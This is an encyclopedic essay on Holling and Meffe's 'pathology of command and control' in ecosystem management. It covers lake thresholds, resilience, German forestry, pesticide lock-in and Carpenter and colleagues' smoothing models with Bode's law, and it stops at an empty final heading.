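# The pathology of command-and-control natural resource management

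## Resilience, thresholds and slow change in ecosystems

In 1996 the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe gave the name "pathology of command and control" to their explanation of why tightly managed forests, fisheries and rangelands sometimes collapse. By command and control they meant heavy central control of an ecosystem to hold one output steady, such as a fixed harvest of timber or fish. (Economists use the same phrase for regulation by rules rather than market incentives.) Holling and Meffe argued that managers who suppress an ecosystem's natural ups and downs to keep output steady also reduce its capacity to absorb shocks, and that this loss of capacity, the pathology, lets a later shock do damage it would not have done before. The argument depends on several ecological ideas, which are easiest to see in a shallow lake.

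### A lake that turns

Most shallow lakes naturally have clear water and a thick growth of plants on the bottom. When farms and towns upstream add phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae, the water may stay almost as clear for years while the phosphorus builds up. Past a certain concentration, the lake abruptly turns cloudy and loses most of its underwater plants. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, counted this among the best-studied sudden changes in any ecosystem.

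The plants account for the delay. They take nutrients out of the water, hold the mud in place against waves, and shelter water fleas, tiny crustaceans that graze on algae, from fish. This keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. Without plants, fish eat the water fleas, algae multiply, and the fish stir up mud as they feed on the bottom, leaving too little light for new plants to establish themselves.

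Each condition therefore maintains itself. Over a middle range of phosphorus, the same lake with the same inflow can stay either clear or turbid, depending on its history. Ecologists call these two conditions alternative stable states, and the point at which the lake shifts from one to the other a threshold. A turbid lake can stay turbid even when phosphorus drops just below the level that killed the plants. For the lake to clear, phosphorus has to fall much further, until algae run short of food even without plants competing for it. The gap between the level at which the lake turns turbid and the level at which it clears again is called hysteresis.

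Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers about 3,000 hectares and averages a metre and a half deep, shows how wide the gap can be between the phosphorus levels at which plants disappear and return. The plants vanished in the late 1960s with phosphorus above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only when it was below 0.10, according to Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. In 1979 water managers cut the yearly phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre to about 1. Algae fell at once to roughly a quarter of their peak, but the water stayed murky. Stoneworts, bottom-growing algae that fill the same role as plants here, later recolonised the shallowest parts, and for some years the water was clear above them but turbid in the deeper parts. The whole lake was clear again from 1996, seventeen years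 after the cut, once commercial fishing had reduced the bream, a bottom-feeding fish, from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

Ibelings and colleagues attributed most of the delay to mud kept in suspension by wind and bream, rather than to phosphorus leaking back out of the mud. They acknowledged that field records alone could not prove cause and effect.

### Slow variables and the trigger

Phosphorus in lake mud is an example of a slow variable, a quantity that changes over years or decades and sets how much shock the system can take. The usual picture of its effect is a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball is the lake's present condition, each valley is a stable state, and the ball must cross a ridge to move from one valley to another. A storm or a fish kill moves the ball, while a slow variable changes the landscape under it. As phosphorus accumulates, the clear-water valley shrinks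 but the ball stays at the bottom, so someone who measures only the water's clarity will notice very little. A shock that the lake has withstood many times before can then push the ball over the ridge.

A hurricane wiped out the water plants in Florida's Lake Apopka in 1947 and probably triggered the collapse of its water quality, but gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake vulnerable. Scheffer and colleagues complained that people in such cases focus on the hurricane and miss the slow loss of resilience behind it. This focus is unhelpful because managers can do little about hurricanes but can measure and reduce a lake's nutrients.

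Researchers disagree about how many real lakes behave this way. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that deeper lakes may respond smoothly, and that a sudden shift is weak evidence by itself, since a lake with only one possible state at each nutrient level can also change steeply. They put more trust in cases where several kinds of evidence agree: repeated shifts, known feedbacks that hold each state in place, and a model that plausibly fits the field data. Davidson and Sayer have since challenged the idea even for shallow lakes. Using data from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America, they concluded that alternative stable states are not needed to explain how algae respond to nutrients over longer periods. In their account, sediment records from three shallow lakes show decades of progressive biological change before the plants disappeared, and no clear sign of a sudden jump.

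Lake Veluwe does not settle the dispute, because long-lived fish and loose mud could delay recovery by many years even in a lake with only one stable state. The dispute matters to the pathology because, as Holling (1996) observed in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, if a system has only one stable state, the only resilience to measure is how it behaves near that state, such as how quickly it returns. A collapse in a managed ecosystem is therefore not necessarily the crossing of a threshold, and each case needs its own evidence. The role of slow variables is better established, since both sides accept that nutrients drive the change in the lake and disagree about whether that change crosses a threshold.

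### Two meanings of resilience

In ordinary speech, a resilient thing bounces back fast. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, called this property stability, the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and still persist, with the same relationships between its populations. By 1996 the everyday sense was so well established that Holling settled for calling it engineering resilience and his own sense ecological resilience. In terms of the ball, engineering resilience is the steepness of the valley's sides and ecological resilience is the valley's width. In a steep, narrow valley, the ball returns quickly after a small push, but a large one sends it out of the valley. Holling and Meffe's argument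 is about ecological resilience, which is what "resilience" without an adjective means from here on.

An ecosystem can be very unstable and still be resilient. The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars feed on fir and spruce in eastern Canada. It is extremely rare for decades at a time, then its numbers explode and it destroys most of the mature balsam fir. When Holling wrote, there had been six such outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest is far from constant, yet it persists, partly because of the outbreaks. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks but suffers most during them, which lets the other trees recover ground. A dense crop of young fir also comes up and feeds later generations of budworm. Holling's interpretation is that the forest is resilient because it is unstable.

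The lake trout catch in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, with no obvious sign of trouble. It then rose for four years before collapsing, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, probably triggered the collapse, although there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling argued that long, heavy fishing had already left the trout unable to withstand further losses, and that something else would have triggered the collapse if the lamprey had not. That last claim is hard to test, and he admitted that there were few well-documented long records and that his sample was biased.

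Wild herds on the semi-arid grasslands of eastern and southern Africa used to graze an area heavily for a while and then move on. Two groups of grasses grew there together. Deep-rooted species could withstand both grazing and drought, while leafier, more productive species outgrew them whenever the herds were away. Each burst of heavy grazing set the leafy grasses back and gave the deep-rooted ones the advantage. Ranchers replaced these bursts with moderate, constant grazing by cattle, so the leafy grasses always had the advantage. As Holling described it, the land produced more, but the deep-rooted grasses and the soil moisture they protected dwindled. The next drought could then turn the whole range into woody shrubland, even though nobody had overgrazed it in the usual sense.

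Holling drew on K. E. F. Watt's analysis of thirty years of Canadian survey data on forest insects. Populations in harsh climates swung widely and survived periodic extremes, while those in mild climates were more constant and coped worse with an unusual year. This correlation across regions is consistent with the idea that a history of variation builds resilience, but it does not prove that removing the variation would destroy it.

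### Disturbance and natural variation

Many fires, floods, droughts and insect outbreaks recur, and the species present in an ecosystem are the ones that have lived with them. In a savanna, occasional fires thin out the woody plants and favour the grass, which fuels the next fire. Where livestock eat too much of the grass, fires no longer spread, shrubs establish themselves in wet years, and the resulting thicket suppresses the grass until the woody plants begin to die. In the forests of Wisconsin, fire restarts a sequence of communities that would otherwise run to its end and stop. Holling saw the apparent instability of those forests, much like the budworm's, as the way the system persists.

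"Natural variation" covers several properties of such events, and managers can change one without changing the others. Size is the most obvious. A budworm outbreak that destroys the mature fir but spares much of the younger growth leaves a different forest from one that destroys everything. Frequency matters because fir needs decades to mature between outbreaks. Timing matters because a run of unusually dry years sets off the budworm only if the fir is mature. The African ranchers changed how grazing varied over time, though they may not have changed the total amount over a decade.

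Patchiness also contributes to resilience, because conditions differ from place to place and disturbance does not strike everywhere at once. In a classic laboratory experiment, C. B. Huffaker and colleagues kept plant-eating mites with the predatory mites that hunt them. In small enclosures where both could move freely, their numbers swung more and more violently. When the experimenters added barriers that slowed the mites' movement, predator and prey persisted together, because mites from surviving patches could recolonize patches where they had died out. Holling noted a similar pattern among tent caterpillars on Vancouver Island, where local populations collapse but some pocket of land still suits them even in the worst years. A manager who makes conditions uniform across a region removes those pockets.

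None of this makes disturbance harmless. The same fire or storm that renews a system with resilience to spare can finish one without it.

### Managing for constancy, managing for persistence

Holling was a Canadian ecologist who came to these ideas through his work on insects. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A selection of influential papers from C.S. “Buzz” Holling (with links)* (2019) lists among his early papers a 1959 study of small mammals preying on the European pine sawfly, a step towards a mathematical theory of predation. In that theory, a predator can eat only so much. While an insect is scarce, its predators can take a growing share of any increase and hold its numbers down. If good weather lifts its numbers beyond what they can eat, the share they take begins to fall and the population rises to a much higher level. The limit on how much predators can eat therefore creates a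 threshold between two states, a pattern the budworm fitted closely.

Holling then extended the argument to whole ecosystems and the people who manage them. An engineer designing a device for a narrow range of predictable conditions is right to aim for constant performance and correct every small departure from it. But a forest or fishery keeps meeting conditions that nobody predicted, so the first concern is whether it will persist. Holling thought these two outlooks could lead to opposite policies. A manager who aims for constancy harvests the surplus with as little fluctuation as possible, while one who aims for persistence keeps options open, considers the region as well as the single site, preserves differences between places, and expects surprises.

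In *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, Lindseth traces the use of "resilience" as a goal for critical infrastructure to the paper. Holling (2006) recalled three graduate students telling him that three of his papers were among the thirteen works most cited in the journal *Ecosystems* between 1998 and 2000.

From the early 1970s, Holling examined a set of management cases that turned a theoretical contrast into a diagnosis. They included budworm spraying in eastern Canada and salmon hatcheries on the Pacific coast. The hatcheries quickly gave fishermen larger and more predictable catches. Sport and commercial fishermen then invested more and fished harder, which drove more and more of the less productive wild stocks to local extinction. The industry came to depend on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity then began to decline. In every case he studied in depth,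 Holling found that agencies grew more short-sighted and industries more dependent. This is a strong pattern, though he chose the cases himself.

Holling grew more confident over time. In 1973 he wrote that it was "at least conceivable" that efforts to secure a maximum sustained fish yield or a constant water supply might raise the chance of extinctions. By 1996 he was writing that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably makes the regulated part less resilient. This is a much stronger claim and needs much more support.

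## The argument against command and control, premise by premise

Holling's claim about lost resilience is one step in a longer argument. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, joined it to a claim about how agencies and industries behave once control appears to work. The whole argument has five premises:

1. Managers pick one output, such as timber or salmon, and hold it steady by suppressing the variation that disturbs it.
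2. For a time, this works.
3. Meanwhile the ecosystem becomes less resilient, and the managers do not notice.
4. Success attracts investment and makes people dependent on the steady supply, while the agency cuts research and monitoring and concentrates on efficiency.
5. A shock that the system would once have absorbed now causes a collapse, and the response is more control.

Premises 2 and 3 are mainly about ecosystems, 1 and 4 are about the people who manage and use them, and 5 is about both.

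### Two senses of "command and control"

Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, argued for separating two senses of the phrase. The economists' sense depends on the policy instrument, while Holling and Meffe's depends on how much central control there is. Fishing communities often make their own rules about gear, which an economist would call command and control even though no central authority imposes them. A central agency could also hold a catch steady by issuing tradable quotas, which economists count as a market instrument.

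Holling and Meffe were less consistent about this than Cox. They defined command and control broadly, as perceiving a problem and then developing and carrying out a solution to control it. The definition covers hygiene, food storage and prisons as well as pest spraying. When they turned to remedies, they used the term in the economists' sense, equating further command and control with regulation, and recommended incentives instead. Their argument gives little support to that preference, because an incentive that rewards a constant harvest would suppress variation just as a rule would.

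### What would count against each premise

Holling's evidence for premise 1 includes a 1995 review of 23 managed ecosystems, which Solving for Pattern's *Buzz Holling on target-based management* (2012) quotes. Managers kept insects and fire at low levels, cattle at intermediate densities and salmon at high numbers. In every case they wanted to reduce fluctuations that caused periodic crises for pulp mills, farmers, fishermen or the recreation business. The argument does not cover agencies that let their main output vary from year to year. If collapse were just as common under those agencies, suppressed variation could not explain it.

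Records of output before and after the policy began are enough to check premise 2. Nobody would invest in the steady supply without early success, so a programme that fails from the start does not illustrate the pathology.

Premise 3 needs the most ecological support. Holling found that successful control had made whole landscapes more uniform and easier to tip into a lasting degraded state. He thought managers missed the change because they had defined the problem too narrowly to look for it. To find out whether this loss of resilience was a general pattern, he compared the ranges of internal temperature that different animals can survive. The range was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, which live with the largest temperature swings, and about 30 for cold-blooded water animals, which the water partly shields from those swings. It was about 20 for birds and mammals,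 which hold their temperature nearly constant.

He called the loss inevitable because of these figures, but they are weak evidence for a claim about forests. They come from comparing groups of animals that evolved apart over millions of years, whereas premise 3 is about changes in one ecosystem within decades of a change in management. Formal models of managed ecosystems give a more direct reason to expect the loss. The best evidence against the premise would be an ecosystem that still withstood droughts, storms and outbreaks as well as similar unmanaged land after managers had suppressed its variation for several generations of its main species.

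Premise 3 alone predicts only a maintenance problem, and premise 4 is needed to explain why nobody does the maintenance. Holling wrote that the ecological changes in his 23 cases "could have been managed" if the agencies and the users of the resource had not changed as well. An agency that keeps measuring the soil or the age of its trees has a chance to see trouble coming and relax its control in time. Agencies that expanded their monitoring after early success would be evidence against premise 4, as would industries that limited their investment to what a bad year could support. The published summary of the 23 cases describes agencies turning from their original objectives to operational efficiency. Holling and Meffe went further and claimed that agencies eliminated research and monitoring, which could be checked case by case against budgets and staff records.

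Premise 5 depends on the size of the shock. If a forest dies in the worst drought on record, or if unmanaged forests nearby die too, there is no need to suppose that management made it less resilient. The claim about the response is also weaker than it looks, because more control is a common response to trouble but not a necessary one. One of Holling's own cases partly contradicts the claim. In the late 1970s, an inventory of New Brunswick's sprayed forests showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills. The crisis led to a new law that reorganised licensing and forest policy and gave local firms more freedom to innovate within regional goals. By the 1980s Holling had begun to think of the pathology as a phase that a crisis could end.

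### German scientific forestry

A much older case illustrates most of the five premises. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony worried about a growing shortage of wood, which threatened the crown's revenue. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) described how their foresters set out to measure the forest, and then to make it easier to measure.

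Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and he used the number of leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree would contain, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the yield of an entire forest. The foresters then began to make real forests resemble the tables by clearing the underbrush, reducing the number of species, often to one, and planting trees of the same age in straight rows.

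The favourite tree was the Norway spruce, which is hardy, fast-growing and valuable. Foresters first saw it as a way to revive overused mixed forests, but Scott reports that the first crop was so profitable that foresters made little effort to restore them. The new plantations reversed the decline in the wood supply. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so a forester might see only success over a whole career.

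The trouble became obvious only after the second planting. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently grown so well because it drew on soil that the old forest had built up over a long period. Clearing away litter and dead wood then left the soil thinner and poorer. Soil fertility was the slow variable here, and its decline did not show in the first crop's yields. Trees of one age and species were also more likely to fall together in a storm, and they suited specialist pests.

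Foresters responded with what they called forest hygiene. They put up boxes for birds that had nested in hollow trees, raised ant colonies for schoolchildren to tend, and reintroduced spiders that had disappeared, but they went on planting a single species of conifer. Scott argues that a forest created through massive intervention came to need more and more of it to survive.

The case fits premises 1 and 2 very well, and it also fits the prediction that managers respond to trouble with more control. It is weaker evidence of a collapse. Growth declined gradually as the soil deteriorated, which could happen without a sudden shock or a threshold. The estimate of 20 to 30 per cent compares spruce with earlier spruce, so it doesn't show whether the old mixed forest would have produced more timber. Peasants had a different complaint, because they lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines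 as soon as the mixed forest was gone, while the plantations were still a commercial success.

### Cox's four paths

Scott was writing about states, and he used the forest as a parable for planned cities and collective farms. Cox combined Scott's argument with Holling and Meffe's and with a 2006 review by the anthropologist James Acheson of how institutions fail to manage resources. Cox objected that the theory existed only in loose prose, so two researchers could test different things under the same name. He broke it into separate elements, each of which a real case either has or lacks. The central element is the technical fix, a standard intervention together with the simplified picture of the ecosystem that justifies it. Four causal paths lead to the fix or away from it.

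| Path | What happens | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | A central authority and its experts become powerful enough to impose a fix on a complex system | Scott and Acheson on central power, experts and weakened local people; Scott alone on faith in planning; Holling and Meffe on complexity |
| Panacea | Managers apply the same fix everywhere, and it suits some places badly | Scott and Acheson |
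| Suppression | Control for the sake of one output removes things the system depends on | Holling and Meffe, and Scott; Acheson and Scott on ignoring local users |
| Lock-in | Managers treat each new symptom and leave the cause alone | Mainly Holling and Meffe, with examples in Scott |

Cox was not entirely consistent about the last row. In his list of elements, he credits Acheson with some of the factors behind lock-in, but in his conclusion he gives Acheson little part in it.

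The enabling path draws most on Scott. He thought the worst disasters of state planning, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania, needed four conditions together. Officials had to simplify society and nature on paper. They also had to hold what he called a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical confidence that experts could redesign both. The state had to be authoritarian, and civil society had to be too weak to resist. Holling's cases needed much less. Budworm spraying and salmon hatcheries flourished in Canada and the United States, where people who depended on the resource pressed politicians to keep the supply steady. Local people often demand control in Holling's account but suffer it in Scott's, so evidence for one account is not automatically evidence for the other.

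Cox distinguished the panacea path, in which a fix adds something that clashes with what is already there, from suppression, in which the fix replaces what was there. His examples of a clash include rice farming in Bali, where Green Revolution specialists introduced changes that worked badly with local pest control and the soil. German forestry had the reach of a panacea. By the end of the nineteenth century it dominated the training of foresters in Europe and the United States, and the British had hired a German to assess the forests of India and Burma. But a fix that suits a place badly can fail at once, without any early success or hidden loss of resilience. Many failures that people blame on central planning may be of this kind, and such failures do not support Holling and Meffe's argument, which concerns suppression and lock-in.

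Even within the suppression path, Scott disagrees with Holling and Meffe about what causes the decline. Scott argued that every formal plan depends on informal processes it cannot create, and fails to the extent that it ignores or suppresses them. In his account, the system deteriorates whether or not a shock arrives. In Holling and Meffe's, the system may look healthy until a disturbance reveals its weakness. The German forest, where the soil failed slowly, is closer to Scott's account.

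### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when early success creates dependence on control and makes it hard to stop. Holling and Meffe argued that a steady supply encourages people to invest in pulp mills, suburbs, farms or fishing boats. Those investments pay only if the supply continues, so their owners deny that anything is wrong, ask for subsidies and press for more control. Holling and Meffe added that environmental groups can make matters worse if they demand only tighter regulation. Lock-in can happen without anyone being foolish, since a mill owner with a loan to repay may have good reason to want one more year of spraying, and will have the same reason the following year.

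Economists call the general phenomenon path dependence. Each step in one direction makes the next more attractive, because switching keeps getting harder. Wolff and Recke (2000), in *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management*, illustrated it with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Balls are added one at a time, and the chance that the next is red depends on the share that is already red. That chance is about 20 per cent when red is rare and about 80 per cent when red is common, and it climbs steeply in between. The share of red swings widely over the first few balls, but after many more it settles near 20 or 80 per cent, depending on luck in the early rounds.

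Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, applied this idea to farming. They asked why chemical pesticides remain dominant when many people claim that integrated pest management is better. Integrated pest management relies on natural enemies, crop rotation and close monitoring of fields, and it accepts some damage where preventing it would cost more than the lost crop. Cowan and Gunby attributed the dominance of pesticides to increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a method becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. One method can then drive out another without being better.

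Pesticides become more attractive as more farmers use them, for several reasons. Farmers and chemical companies have long experience with them, while integrated pest management takes years to learn and has to be adapted to each crop and region. Research is expensive to do but cheap to share, and Wolff and Recke cite Cowan and Gunby's figure that research spending on chemical control had been about five times that on biological control. Farmers also know roughly what spraying will achieve but are less sure of the alternatives, and they have little reason to pay for experiments that would mostly benefit other people. Some users of integrated pest management said they had trouble getting credit for anything except pesticides.

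Insecticide also drifts across field boundaries and kills the predatory insects that neighbouring farmers rely on, and predators that wander into a sprayed field die there. Every farmer who sprays therefore makes it more expensive for the others to stop. If all the farmers in a district switched together, they might all be better off, but the first few to switch alone would lose money. Wolff and Recke concluded that a programme should start with a cluster of adjoining farms, because scattered volunteers would be much less likely to succeed.

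They applied this to tomato growers in Ghana. Farmers there had once controlled pests mainly by leaving land fallow for some years. As the population grew, they shortened the fallow periods and used cheap, subsidised pesticides instead. Knowledge of the older methods faded. By the late 1990s growers were spending up to 500 US dollars per hectare on pesticides, more than on anything else, while yields per hectare were falling. Rotating crops would have helped, but each district had a reputation for one crop and traders who specialised in it, so a farmer who rotated would have needed new buyers for at least three other crops. Some of Ghana's cocoa farmers had escaped a similar bind by accident, when bush fires destroyed their plantations in 1983. With no trees left to protect, they turned to growing vegetables.

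Lock-in explains the persistence of pesticides only if the alternative is better for farmers. Wolff and Recke assumed that it was, and referred readers to other work for the evidence. If spraying earns more, farmers will keep spraying even if they aren't locked in. A fair test would help a group of neighbouring farms switch together, with training and credit, and then withdraw the help. If the farms stayed with the new method, lock-in had probably been the obstacle. If some went back to spraying although their neighbours had not, pesticides probably earned them more.

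Also, no central agency tells the farmers to spray. Lock-in can therefore arise from thousands of independent decisions, and breaking up an agency would not necessarily end it. Cox made the same point about communities that manage their own resources. Citing studies of irrigators in Colorado and fishers in the Dominican Republic, he wrote that such groups are quite capable of choosing a technical remedy for a symptom and avoiding the underlying problem.

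### Single goals and unavoidable control

Managing for one goal does not always damage everything else. The United States Endangered Species Act works largely through individual species, in the hope that protecting a species will also protect the whole habitat it needs. Cox took this counter-argument seriously, and noted that conservationists have long disagreed about whether the approach works. Whether managing for one goal harms the rest of an ecosystem depends largely on whether managers can find a substitute for what the ecosystem provides. A hatchery can replace a spawning stream, and fertiliser can replace rotting wood, at least for a time. If a bird needs a whole tract of old forest, there may be no substitute, and anyone who wants to keep the bird has to keep the forest. Managers will look for substitutes even then, as they did with the German nest boxes.

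This objection refutes only a crude version of premise 1, in which having a single goal is enough to cause the harm, because Holling and Meffe defined the pathology by the loss of natural variation. Managing land solely to protect a plant that germinates only after fire would keep fire in the system. Holding a wetland's water level constant for a single bird species could still do the damage they described.

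A more basic difficulty is that nobody can manage anything without some control and some simplification. Holling and Meffe conceded this at the outset. They listed safe houses, stored food, hygiene and medicine among the benefits of control, and wrote that the desire for it is, within certain arenas, "undeniably to our individual and collective benefit". Cox added that a fishery with no control gives everyone a reason to overfish, and that an agency which tried to measure everything would run out of money first. Scott's example of simplification that works is the modern beehive. Taking honey from an old straw hive often meant destroying the colony. The modern hive keeps the honey apart from the young bees, in frames that a beekeeper can lift out and inspect, so the colony survives the harvest.

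Holling and Meffe answered that control goes wrong when people apply it to a natural world that is complex, nonlinear and poorly understood. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can always say that managers misunderstood the systems that collapsed and understood the ones that lasted. The golden rule, which is to retain "critical" types and ranges of variation, has a similar problem, since managers must understand a system well enough to judge which variation is critical. The theory makes a testable prediction only if it provides a way to identify poorly understood systems before their outcomes are known.

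Holling drew a more useful distinction when he returned to warm-blooded animals, which have flourished despite being tightly regulated. They keep their body temperature close to the level that would kill them, using five mechanisms that range from evaporative cooling to burning more energy. None is especially efficient, but their working ranges overlap and they respond continuously to change. Holling saw something similar in the 35 species of insect-eating birds that help determine when budworm outbreaks occur in eastern Canada, since some hunt hardest when caterpillars are scarce and others when they are plentiful. By his own account, then, losing resilience in the regulated part need not lead to collapse, provided the control is varied and stays sensitive to what it controls. Such control also takes a lot of energy. A warm-blooded animal's metabolism uses ten times as much as a cold-blooded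 animal's, and an agency whose main aim has become efficiency would find that kind of redundancy hard to defend.

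## How steadier output in the short run can raise the risk of collapse

Holling's view that regulation inevitably reduces resilience relied heavily on a comparison between warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals. Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) examined the effect of smoothing more directly in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*. They added an imaginary manager who wanted steadier conditions to standard models of three managed ecosystems, and compared the results with and without smoothing.

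Carpenter and colleagues asked whether reducing fluctuation over two to four years, roughly the length of a term in office or an agency programme, changes a system's safe operating space. This is the range of conditions within which the system is unlikely to cross a known threshold. For a lake, it might be all the rates of phosphorus inflow at which the water reliably stays clear. A manager who knows the limits of this range might decide how much fluctuation to allow within it based on convenience, and steady supplies do help farmers, mills and towns to plan.

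### Three imaginary managers

The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. With no random shocks, the model lake stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flow into it each year. This range is the safe operating space for clear water. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms. Between the two figures it never settles, because phosphorus keeps cycling between the mud and the water.

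The manager in this model runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes to the discharge to offset the shocks of recent years, without changing the average load. This steadies the lake's phosphorus in the short run by reducing fluctuations with periods of less than about six years. But longer fluctuations become larger, and the lake spends less of its time clear. It also begins to leave the clear state at a lower average load than it would without the smoothing.

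The second model represents a fish stock. At a moderate rate of fishing, the stock has a high stable level and a low one, separated by an unstable point. As fishing intensifies, the high level and the unstable point move closer together until both disappear and the stock falls to the low level. Carpenter and colleagues simulated two kinds of manager. One offset the environmental shocks directly, which they admitted would be impossible in many real ecosystems. The other watched the catch and adjusted it each year to keep the total steady, as a real agency might.

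Under both managers, the stock collapsed at a lower fishing pressure than it did without smoothing. The first manager's result is easier to interpret because offsetting the shocks changed only the pattern of fluctuation, as it did in the lake. Steadying the catch also raised the average catch slightly, so part of the damage came from heavier fishing.

In the third model, cattle graze a savanna where grass competes with woody plants. The savanna has two stable states, one with both and one with only woody plants. Adding cattle brings the mixed state closer to collapse. The manager steadies the amount of grass from year to year by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants. Without this smoothing, the grass declined gradually and then levelled off as cattle numbers rose. When the manager smoothed the grass supply, the grass disappeared altogether at stocking levels that the unsmoothed savanna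 had withstood.

Carpenter and colleagues also had the savanna manager do the reverse, damping the long swings in the grass and letting the short ones grow. Grass then stayed abundant at every stocking level they tried. The outcome therefore depended on which fluctuations the manager removed, not on intervention as such.

### Where the fluctuation goes

Any record of ups and downs can be treated as a mix of cycles of different lengths, from those that reverse every year to those that last for decades. A variance spectrum is a graph of how much of the fluctuation comes from cycles of each length. If every frequency contributes equally, the fluctuation is called white noise. If long cycles dominate, it is called red noise, because red light has the longest wavelengths of visible light. Many ecological records are already red, and smoothing made the spectrum redder in all three models.

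A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let e(t) be the shock in year t, such as an unusually large inflow to a lake, and suppose shocks in different years are independent. Without smoothing, an inflow one unit above normal returns to normal the next year. A manager who dislikes jumps brings it down in two steps, so the excess is 1 in the first year, 0.6 in the second and zero in the third. The excess inflow in year t is then e(t) + 0.6e(t−1).

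The fastest cycle that yearly data can show goes up one year and down the next. In such a cycle, last year's shock has the opposite sign to this year's, so the two partly cancel and leave 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 of the original swing. Variance depends on the square of the swing, so it falls to 0.16 of its original value. In a very slow cycle, last year's shock is almost the same as this year's, so the two add up to 1.6 times the original swing and the variance rises to 2.56 times the original. For a cycle that repeats f times a year, the variance is multiplied by 1.36 + 1.2 cos(2πf).

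| Length of cycle | Variance relative to no smoothing | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.16 | −1.83 |
| 3 years | 0.76 | −0.27 |
| 4 years | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| 6 years | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| 10 years | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Extremely long | 2.56 | 0.94 |

Cycles shorter than about 3.35 years weaken, and longer ones strengthen. The variance of year-to-year changes falls by 24 per cent, so a manager who watches only those changes will think the policy is working. But the overall variance rises by 36 per cent, and the variance of a ten-year total rises to about 2.4 times its previous level. In a lake whose mud stores phosphorus for years, the ten-year total may matter more than the amount in any single year.

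The logarithm of the multiplier averages exactly zero over all frequencies. The logarithms for the six rows above do not average to zero because the rows are not evenly spaced in frequency. The reduction covers only about two-fifths of the frequencies but is deeper than the increase, which covers the rest. The zero average follows from a standard integral that Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) use in a proof in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*. The average of ln(1 − 2a cos x + a²) over a full circle is zero whenever a lies between −1 and 1, and a = −0.6 gives the multiplier in the example.

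They were proving a version of Bode's law, which engineers also call the waterbed effect. It applies to linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the response. Suppose such a system is stable when left alone, and a controller corrects it by reacting to measured errors. At each frequency, the controller shrinks or amplifies disturbances by some factor. Under Bode's law, the logarithm of this factor averages zero over all frequencies for any controller design, so a controller that reduces fluctuations at some timescales must amplify them at others.

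In the printed version of a 1989 lecture, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer of a controller to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one place to another but never get rid of it. The constraint arises because the controller reacts to shocks after they happen. A true average of two years would shrink this year's shock as well as last year's, but a manager who learns of a shock only afterwards has to take it in full. Better forecasts might loosen this constraint.

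Systems that are unstable when left alone are harder to control. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example of a magnetic levitation device, in which an uncorrected error grows by about 22 per cent at each time step. Feedback then amplifies disturbances by an average of 22 per cent on the same logarithmic scale, instead of leaving them unchanged on average. Stein used the example of a broomstick balanced on a hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, and below a certain length nobody can react quickly enough to keep it upright. By analogy, a fish stock would be harder to hold near a level it tends to move away from than near one it naturally returns to.

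Bode's law does not determine which cycles grow. Stein's ditch digger removed slow errors and amplified fast ones. The managers in the three models did the opposite, damping fast fluctuations and amplifying slow ones, because people complain about the changes they notice from year to year. If bad years come in runs, a manager can even reduce the total variance by damping the slow cycles, since the first bad year gives some warning of the next. This is not possible in the worked example, where the shocks are independent.

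Real lakes and pastures are nonlinear. Carpenter and colleagues called their lake result analogous to Bode's law and acknowledged that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear ecosystems. The law makes the simulation results easier to understand, but it does not guarantee that a real lake would behave the same way.

### A change in the shocks or in the ecosystem?

Slow fluctuations are dangerous near a threshold because they keep pushing in the same direction. A fish stock may recover from a bad year if a good one follows, but five moderately bad years in a row can push it past the threshold.

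This mechanism differs from Holling's because smoothing changes only the shocks, not the ecosystem itself, both in the lake model and in the fish model where the manager offsets the shocks. The figures of 1.47 and 1.84 still describe how the lake would behave without shocks, and the lake can absorb any given shock as well as before. It turns turbid at a lower average load because it is now exposed to more dangerous sequences of shocks.

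Carpenter and colleagues described this as a change in the boundaries of the safe operating space. That description is fair for someone choosing an average load, because a load that used to be safe no longer is. Holling claimed a slightly different loss, in which the system becomes less able to absorb the same shock. His African grassland changed physically as the deep-rooted grasses dwindled. Smoothing can therefore bring a collapse closer in two separate ways, and the cleanest simulations support only the first, the change in which loads are safe.

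### Lost information and lost hardiness

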